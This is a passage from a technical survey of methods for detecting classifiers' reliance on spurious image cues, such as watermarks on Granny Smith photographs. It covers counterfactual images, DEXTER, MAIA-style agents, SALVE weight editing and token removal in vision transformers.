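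The newest measurements concern multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026, on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. GPT-4 proposed up to 32 cues for each class, which were used instead of the cues that neural PCA had found. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was present. *SpurLens* asked each model whether it saw the class object and compared its answers for the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs. For each class, it reported the cue that made the largest difference.

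| Model | Says yes, object present: with cue / without | Says yes, object absent: with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% / 91.7% | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% / 83.3% | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% / 72.9% | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% / 77.3% | 18.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% / 83.8% | 5.2% / 0.2% |

Reporting only the most effective cue exaggerates these differences. Suppose a model recognizes an object in 95% of photographs whether or not any cue is present. The difference in recognition rate between two random sets of 50 photographs then has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The largest of 20 independent differences averages about 8 points, which is more than the 6.7-point difference for Qwen2-VL when the object is present.

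Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the effects are statistically significant. The false positives in the last column are harder to attribute to selection, because the models rarely made this mistake without the cue. The cue multiplied their rate by about 10 for Qwen3.5, although the paper reports a factor of "at least 18" for all five models.

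Qwen3.5 did worse than the older Qwen2-VL in both columns, but Hosseini and colleagues caution against comparing models directly because the reported cue can differ between models. The figures suggest that models trained on far more than ImageNet still make mistakes of this kind, but they do not show whether those models rely on the feeders, flags and handwriting that neural PCA found.

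## Methods that generate or edit images to test reliance

Photographs with a cue usually differ from photographs without it in other ways. A picture of a bird feeder may have different light, colours and plants from a picture of a hummingbird in a forest, so a difference in the classifier's output can't be attributed to the feeder alone. Editing the cue in or out of one photograph, or generating images with and without it, makes it clearer whether the cue caused the difference. Other methods change the network's weights or delete part of its input and measure how the output changes.

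### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of a given photograph changed just enough to alter the classifier's decision. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a photograph x₀, choose a target class k, and search for the image x that does the following:

maximize log P(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε

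Here P(k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to class k, and ε is a budget for the total change. The size of the change is

‖x − x₀‖_p = ( Σ |x_i − x₀_i|^p )^(1/p)

where the sum runs over every colour value in the image. The photograph and the budget do the work of a prior, because they keep the search close to a real image without an image generator.

The exponent p determines how widely the change spreads across the image. With p = 1, Boreiko and colleagues got a few pixels in extreme colours, and with p = 2 they got changes all over the background. They settled on p = 1.5. Their formula for the best single step shows why p = 1.5 concentrates the change more than p = 2. Let w_i be the gradient at pixel i. If no pixel reaches pure black or white, the best change to pixel i is proportional to |w_i| for p = 2 and to |w_i|² for p = 1.5. A pixel with a tenth of another's gradient therefore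 receives a tenth of its change when p = 2 and a hundredth when p = 1.5.

The search repeats two operations. It finds the image s within the budget that would raise the log-probability most if the gradient stayed constant, and then moves part of the way there:

x_new = (1 − γ)x + γs

Since x and s are both within the budget, so is every image between them. The researchers ran 75 steps from each of five random starts and kept the image with the highest probability.

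On an ordinary ResNet-50, the search reached high confidence without adding anything recognizable, as happens with adversarial examples. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which was less accurate (57.5% versus 76.0%).

Eighteen machine learning researchers judged the results for 94 photographs. They rated 38% of the images made with p = 1.5 as realistic, compared with 34% for p = 2, and found meaningful features of the target class in 63% and 64%, respectively. An image that showed only a spurious cue would probably score poorly for meaningful features, although an auditor would learn more from it.

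### The watermark on the Granny Smiths

Boreiko and colleagues noticed that images optimized for "granny smith", a green apple, kept gaining letter-like shapes. The network correctly classified one photograph of a bell pepper with a probability of 0.95, but after optimization it classified the image as a Granny Smith with a probability of 0.94. Almost none of the class's training photographs contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They found watermarks in 90 of the roughly 1,300 photographs, and 53 of those 90 came from the stock agency iStockphoto.

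They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to real test photographs. The prediction for the bell pepper again changed to "granny smith", with a probability of 0.65. The table shows the effect on the whole test set. Precision is the share of photographs labelled "granny smith" that show a Granny Smith apple.

| Network | Accuracy on all classes, before and after | Precision for "granny smith", before and after | Photographs wrongly labelled "granny smith", before and after |
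|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (Noisy Student) | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 3 → 13 |

The paper does not report the counts in the last column. They can be calculated from its percentages if the test set contains 30 photographs of Granny Smiths, a number consistent with all the precision and recall figures. With 30 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, the test set would contain about 30,000 photographs.

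On that reading, the drop in precision is less dramatic than it looks, and the bell pepper is a striking but atypical example. The ordinary ResNet-50 mistook only 22 of some 30,000 watermarked photographs for a Granny Smith. Adebayo and colleagues would call a network "normal" if a cue flipped fewer than 10% of its predictions, and this cue flipped fewer than 0.1%.

The watermark does seem to shift predictions toward "Granny smith", however. It lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 13.7 points, which is about 4,100 additional errors, or an average of four per class. "Granny smith" received 19. For the robust network, the class received 13, compared with an average of two, and for EfficientNet it received 10, compared with an average of less than one. Boreiko and colleagues attribute many of the other errors to lines in the watermark that resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels.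 They did not try a different watermark, which would have shown whether the effect depends on this one.

They also suggest that the EfficientNet result is evidence of similar watermarks in JFT-300M, a private dataset that Google used to train the network. But Google also trained the network on ImageNet, which alone could explain the effect.

The counterfactual images correctly showed whether lettering raises or lowers the score. Measuring how much a real watermark changes the score required the test on real photographs, because the optimizer can draw lettering that has a far stronger effect than any stock agency's watermark.

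### Why a cage appeared without a shark

In another case, the researchers started from a photograph of a coral reef. Raising the score for "tiger shark" made a shark appear from the left, but raising the score for "white shark" made a grid of bars appear. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver with the camera.

The search can add whatever raises the target class's score to any photograph, so it did not need one with a shark or a cage in it, as an attribution map would have. The training photographs later helped explain where the bars came from.

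The budget also helps to reveal such cues. In the earlier score, o + 0.9w(1 − o), let o now be the strength of the shark and w the strength of the bars. Ordinary activation maximization ends with the shark alone. Suppose that painting a complete shark takes 80 units of change, painting the bars takes 40, and the budget is 50. Using the whole budget on the shark gives a score of 0.63, while the bars alone give 0.9, so the search will favour the bars. With a budget of 80 or more, it can paint the whole shark, which scores 1, and the bars add nothing. Because a cue can appear at a small budget and disappear at a large one, there is good reason to let the viewer vary the budget, as Boreiko and colleagues advise.

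A cue that requires more change to the image than the object does is at a disadvantage. Suppose an outline covers 100 pixels with a gradient of 1, and a scanner's trace covers 10,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.1. With p = 2, the outline and the trace each contribute half of the score increase from the best step. With p = 1.5, the trace contributes only 9%, and each of its pixels changes by a hundredth as much as an outline pixel. The exponent that makes the images easier to read therefore also hides cues spread thinly over the whole image. Robust training may already have removed the network's response to such cues.

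The evidence for the cage-bar cue consists of the synthesized images and the training photographs, because Boreiko and colleagues did not paste cage bars into real photographs. The same is true of a third case, in which fingers and faces appeared in images optimized for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up to the camera. Boreiko and colleagues do not report how many classes they looked through to find these three cases, so it is unknown how often the method misses a cue.

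### Counterfactuals from a diffusion model

The other way to get realistic changes is to search only among images that a generator can make, which in principle removes the need for a robust classifier. Boreiko and colleagues tried this with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, they adjusted the image to raise the classifier's score for the target class, with a penalty for distance from the original photograph. The resulting edits often changed the whole picture or showed no features of the target class.

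The best penalty strength also varied by photograph. It was 0.2 for turning a cougar into a cheetah and 0.025 for turning a fig into a pineapple, while none of the values worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. The trial used only three photographs and an adapted version of someone else's method, so it is weak evidence of what later diffusion methods can do. It also did not include a known spurious cue. A diffusion model that had rarely seen watermarks might turn the bell pepper into a convincing apple without ever drawing the lettering.

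### DiffExplainer and DEXTER

A text-to-image model offers another way to search, because one can optimize the prompt and leave the image to the model. DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues, optimizes a soft prompt, a list of numbers that takes the place of words. The pictures can be realistic, but nobody can read the prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaced it with actual words. For one class, their method works as follows:

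1. Begin with a sentence that has gaps, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. Let BERT fill the gaps. A learned vector of 768 numbers, placed in front of the sentence, steers its choices. It is the only thing that training changes.
3. Pass the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture.
4. Run the classifier on the picture and compute the loss −log P(class). For a unit inside the network, the loss is minus its activation.
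5. Send the gradient back through the classifier, the image generator and BERT to the learned vector, and repeat.

Choosing a word is a discrete step, which normally has no gradient. DEXTER uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, that picks one word but passes back a gradient as if the choice were smooth. The gradient was still too weak after passing through three networks, so Carnemolla and colleagues tracked which word in each gap had the lowest average loss so far and added a second loss that trains BERT to predict that word. With this second loss, the classifier recognized 75% of the pictures made from the final multi-word prompts, compared with 12% without it.

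To write a report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. A language model, GPT-4o mini, describes each picture in one sentence. A second instance of the model reads the descriptions, lists the attributes the classifier seems to use, and labels the class as biased or unbiased. Finding the prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

### Results on Salient ImageNet

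Carnemolla and colleagues picked 30 classes from Salient ImageNet. Crowd workers had labelled all five examined neurons spurious in 15 of the classes and core in the other 15. For each class, the researchers generated 100 images from each of four prompts and counted how many the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious neurons | Classes with core neurons |
|---|---|---|
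| Class name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's pictures | 33% | 48% |
| Words found by DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

The first row may be the most informative because it shows that the classifier usually recognized a lion when the prompt asked for one, but often failed to recognize objects such as a puck, whose surroundings it had learned along with the object. DEXTER's words helped mainly with classes like the puck. Results varied greatly between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 points even for DEXTER, so an average over 15 classes is imprecise. The DiffExplainer score comes from captions rather than the soft prompts themselves, and it may be low partly because of what the captions left out.

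A second experiment came closer to measuring reliance. A language model extracted the most prominent cue from each class's report. The researchers then compared 100 pictures made from the class name with 100 made from the class name plus the cue. Adding the cue raised the average recognition rate from 64.7% to 81.1%, a gain of 16 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 25). The rate rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven that were already at 100%, and fell in three. The largest gain was 81 points, for "miniskirt", and "puck" rose from 0% to 79%. For "rifle", the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the rate by 17 points.

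Carnemolla and colleagues take this as proof that the reports describe what the classifier uses and not something the language model invented. The averages support that, but adding words to a prompt changes the whole image. Given the prompt "space bar", an image generator may draw a bar in outer space. Adding a cue that mentions a keyboard would then raise recognition by making the generator draw the right object, even if the classifier used nothing around the object. Adding the cue to an image that already showed the right key would separate the two explanations.

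They also tested whether BERT or Stable Diffusion could bias the result by starting some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final scores were about the same as without the misleading word, so the search can recover from a bad start. This test would not detect a bias in the generator such as drawing grass under every lawn mower, because that bias would be present whichever word the search started from.

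### Waterbirds, CelebA and FairFaces

Three other tests used datasets with a known cue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. DEXTER, run four times per class with one gap in the sentence, found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. All eight words describe places rather than birds, so in this case the method found the cue without photographs or anyone naming it.

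The CelebA result is less clear. The task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and few of the blond ones are men. The four words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Woman" and "girl" indicate gender, but a reader unaware of the imbalance might take all four words as an ordinary description of a portrait.

Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training photographs into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 91.3% for CelebA and 90.5% for Waterbirds, compared with 47.7% and 62.6% for ordinary training. Sorting by the datasets' own group labels gave 90.0% and 89.9%, so the words worked about as well as the labels. Sorting and retraining both use the photographs, so the paper's description of the method as needing no data applies only to finding the words.

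For FairFaces, the researchers trained two networks to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In the first network's training data, men were overrepresented among the young and women among the old. The second network's data was balanced. DEXTER reported bias in both classes of the first network and in neither class of the second. Its reports mentioned the gender imbalance, but they also suggested biases in skin tone, facial features and expression, which the researchers had not planted. These could be real, or they could come from the way Stable Diffusion depicts young faces. An auditor who did not know which bias had been planted would have had several candidates and no measurement to choose between them.

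One hundred crowd workers rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. The workers already knew which network was biased, so the score shows that the reports agreed with what they knew, not that people could have learned it from the reports. The reports also resembled ones that the same language model wrote from training photographs, with similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.92. It is hard to tell how much of this similarity comes from the common format without a score for reports on unrelated classifiers.

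### What a sentence leaves out

Zhou and colleagues object to this whole approach. A prompt can only select among the distributions of pictures that some prompt produces, and the tilted distribution, which describes how a unit's activation reshapes natural images, may not be one of them. Let q be the pictures from any prompt whose average activation is at least m, let p be natural images, and let q_β be the tilted distribution with average activation m. Then

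KL(q‖p) − KL(q_β‖p) ≥ KL(q‖q_β)

The left side measures how much further the prompt's pictures are from natural images than they need to be. The right side is zero only if the prompt reproduces the tilted distribution exactly. The inequality follows from the earlier expression for KL(q‖q_β), because replacing the average activation under q with the smaller number m can only lower the left side.

If no sentence makes Stable Diffusion draw a spurious cue, such as a particular scanner's trace, then DEXTER cannot, by changing the sentence, raise the activation of a unit that responds to that cue. This can happen even when the cue has an ordinary name like "watermark", because the classifier may respond to one agency's watermark, which the generator may be unable to reproduce.

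How much this matters depends on the unit. Zhou and colleagues concede that prompts can work for a classifier's outputs, which usually have names, but expect them to fail for internal features that are hard to describe. Their experiments on DINOv3 support this expectation for DiffExplainer. They did not test DEXTER, whose prompts are more restricted than DiffExplainer's because they must consist of words. DEXTER has succeeded only with cues that a few common words can describe, such as water, so its successes do not contradict the objection.

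The report stage loses more information because GPT-4o mini is instructed to describe each picture in one short sentence with its key attributes. A faint watermark that appeared in all 50 pictures could easily be missing from every description.

### Automated agents

MAIA, an automated agent from 2024, compares images in a series of experiments. It proposes a cue, makes images with and without it, and measures the difference in the network's response. DEXTER's second experiment on Salient ImageNet ran a similar test once per class with a fixed design, whereas an agent can choose its next experiment after seeing the last result.

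A single comparison can miss a cue that affects the classifier only when the object is absent, such as the watermark w in o + 0.9w(1 − o), where o is the object. DEXTER's check always kept the class name in the prompt, so it could have missed such a cue. To catch it, an agent would have to try all four combinations of object and watermark, with each present or absent.

A test of reliance would also need enough images. Suppose a cue raises the share of pictures that a classifier assigns to a class from 60% to 70%. With 100 pictures with the cue and 100 without it, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real effect of 10 points could easily look like chance. False alarms become likely when an agent tests many cues. If it tries 20 cues that have no effect, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Retesting the cue with the largest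 measured effect on new images would catch most of these errors.

An agent still has to propose a cue before it can test it. A model trained on text about photographs can easily guess grass, water or fingers, and might guess a diver's cage. It is much less likely to guess a watermark from one stock agency on photographs of one kind of apple.

### Editing the network

One can also change how strongly the network uses a learned feature and leave the image unchanged. Flovik's *SALVE* (2025) does this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations just before the final layer. The experiments mostly use Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

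Let c_j be the entry for neuron j in the direction of the chosen feature. To suppress the feature, SALVE multiplies the weight from neuron j to each class by

max(0, 1 − α·|c_j|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus enhances the feature. The edit is therefore gradual, and it stays in the weights. When Flovik suppressed the main feature for "church", accuracy on churches fell almost to zero and the other classes hardly changed.

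A less specific feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because the network also recognized churches by their windows and steeples. Enhancing the feature lowered accuracy on chain saws slightly, and suppressing it raised accuracy slightly. Flovik interprets this as a spurious negative correlation, in which a tower counts as evidence against a chain saw. Such edits can reveal cues that count against a class, which a visualization of the class would not show.

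To measure how much a class depends on a feature, Flovik calculates the smallest α that brings the class's logit to zero, leaving out the constant b_c. For weak edits it is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σ w_j·x_j / Σ |c_j|·w_j·x_j

where x_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j its weight for the class. A low value means that a weak edit is enough.

This is not the same as reliance on a cue, because the formula ignores the sign of c_j and the edit weakens everything that passes through the affected neurons. Suppose an object adds 1 to each of two neurons, a watermark adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, and the class gives both neurons a weight of 1. The watermark has no effect on the logit. But the entries of its direction are 0.71 and −0.71, so suppressing it shrinks both weights just as much as suppressing the object would. On a photograph of the object with no watermark, the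 logit reaches zero at α = 1.41. Features that share fewer neurons interfere less, and the small side effects in Flovik's experiments suggest that most of his features interfered little. But the chain saw result was itself a small side effect, and he did not confirm it by adding towers to photographs of chain saws.

SALVE works on ordinary networks, and nobody has to name a cue in advance. But its autoencoder can learn only features that occur in the images it is given, and a person still has to interpret them. Flovik's main experiments had no planted cue.

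### Removing pieces of the input

A vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. It can process any number of tokens, so a tester can remove a patch by omitting its token. Painting the patch grey would instead add a grey square to the image, and the network's response to that square could be mistaken for an effect of removing the original content.

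*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026, uses this to measure reliance on parts of real photographs. For a correctly classified photograph, the method removes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the right class falls. It then compares tokens inside a box around the object with those outside it:

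A-TSI = (average fall for tokens outside the box) / (average fall for tokens inside it)

M-TSI = (largest fall outside the box) / (largest fall inside it)

A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. The second measure, M-TSI, is better for small cues. Suppose 100 tokens lie outside the box and one of them covers a watermark. Removing that token lowers the probability by 0.3, while removing any other outside token has no effect. If removing a token inside the box lowers the probability by 0.02 on average and by 0.05 at most, A-TSI is 0.15 and M-TSI is 6, so only M-TSI would raise suspicion.

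The method changes the input and measures the output, which is close to a direct test of reliance, and it does not require anyone to guess the cue. But it needs photographs that contain the cue, with a box around the object in each. It shows where in the image the influence comes from, and a person must then decide what is there. A watermark printed across the object lies inside the box, so the method counts it as part of the object.

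Removing one token at a time can also miss a cue that covers several. If a watermark spans ten tokens and the network can recognize it from any five, it will still recognize the watermark after one is removed. Even removing the whole watermark would not reveal the reliance if the watermark affects the output only when the object is absent, because every photograph in the test shows the object.

*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) aims to find spurious cues without hand-drawn boxes. For each class, Dammu and Shah train a small model to predict which photographs the classifier gets wrong, and use it to produce a heatmap of the features that belong to the class. They suspect a spurious cue where this heatmap differs from an ordinary attribution map. The method flagged 35% to 40% of test images, but nobody checked how many of the flags were right.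 Dammu and Shah warn that the small model may treat the cue as part of the class if nearly every photograph has it, a weakness that hand-drawn boxes do not have.

### Three questions to ask of each method

| Method | Does it need images that contain the cue? | Must someone name the cue first? | Does it measure reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images (Boreiko and colleagues) | No | No, but a person must recognize it in the result | Only after a further test on real photographs |
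| DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues) | No, but the generator must be able to draw it | No, but words for it must exist | Partly, by adding the cue to the prompts of generated pictures |
| Agents such as MAIA | No, if a tool can draw it | Yes, the agent must propose it | Yes, for the images it makes |
| SALVE (Flovik) | Yes | No, but a person must interpret the feature | It measures the effect of changing weights, not of changing the cue |
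| Token-based detection | Yes, with a box around each object | No | Yes, for one patch at a time |

Counterfactual images can suggest a cue when no photograph of it is available, and token removal can check the cue on real photographs once someone has found some. The watermark on the Granny Smiths required both steps, although Boreiko and colleagues checked it by adding the watermark instead of removing patches.

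The trace a scanner leaves in an X-ray would be difficult for every method in the table. Counterfactual images tend to suppress it, an image generator cannot be prompted to draw it with ordinary words, and it appears both inside and outside any box drawn on the image. A sparse autoencoder might learn a separate feature for it, because the trace can affect the activations without being visible. The top images for that feature would all come from one scanner, but a person looking at them would see only X-rays. Sorting the images by the scanner recorded in the hospital's files would reveal the connection, if someone thought to check the scanner.
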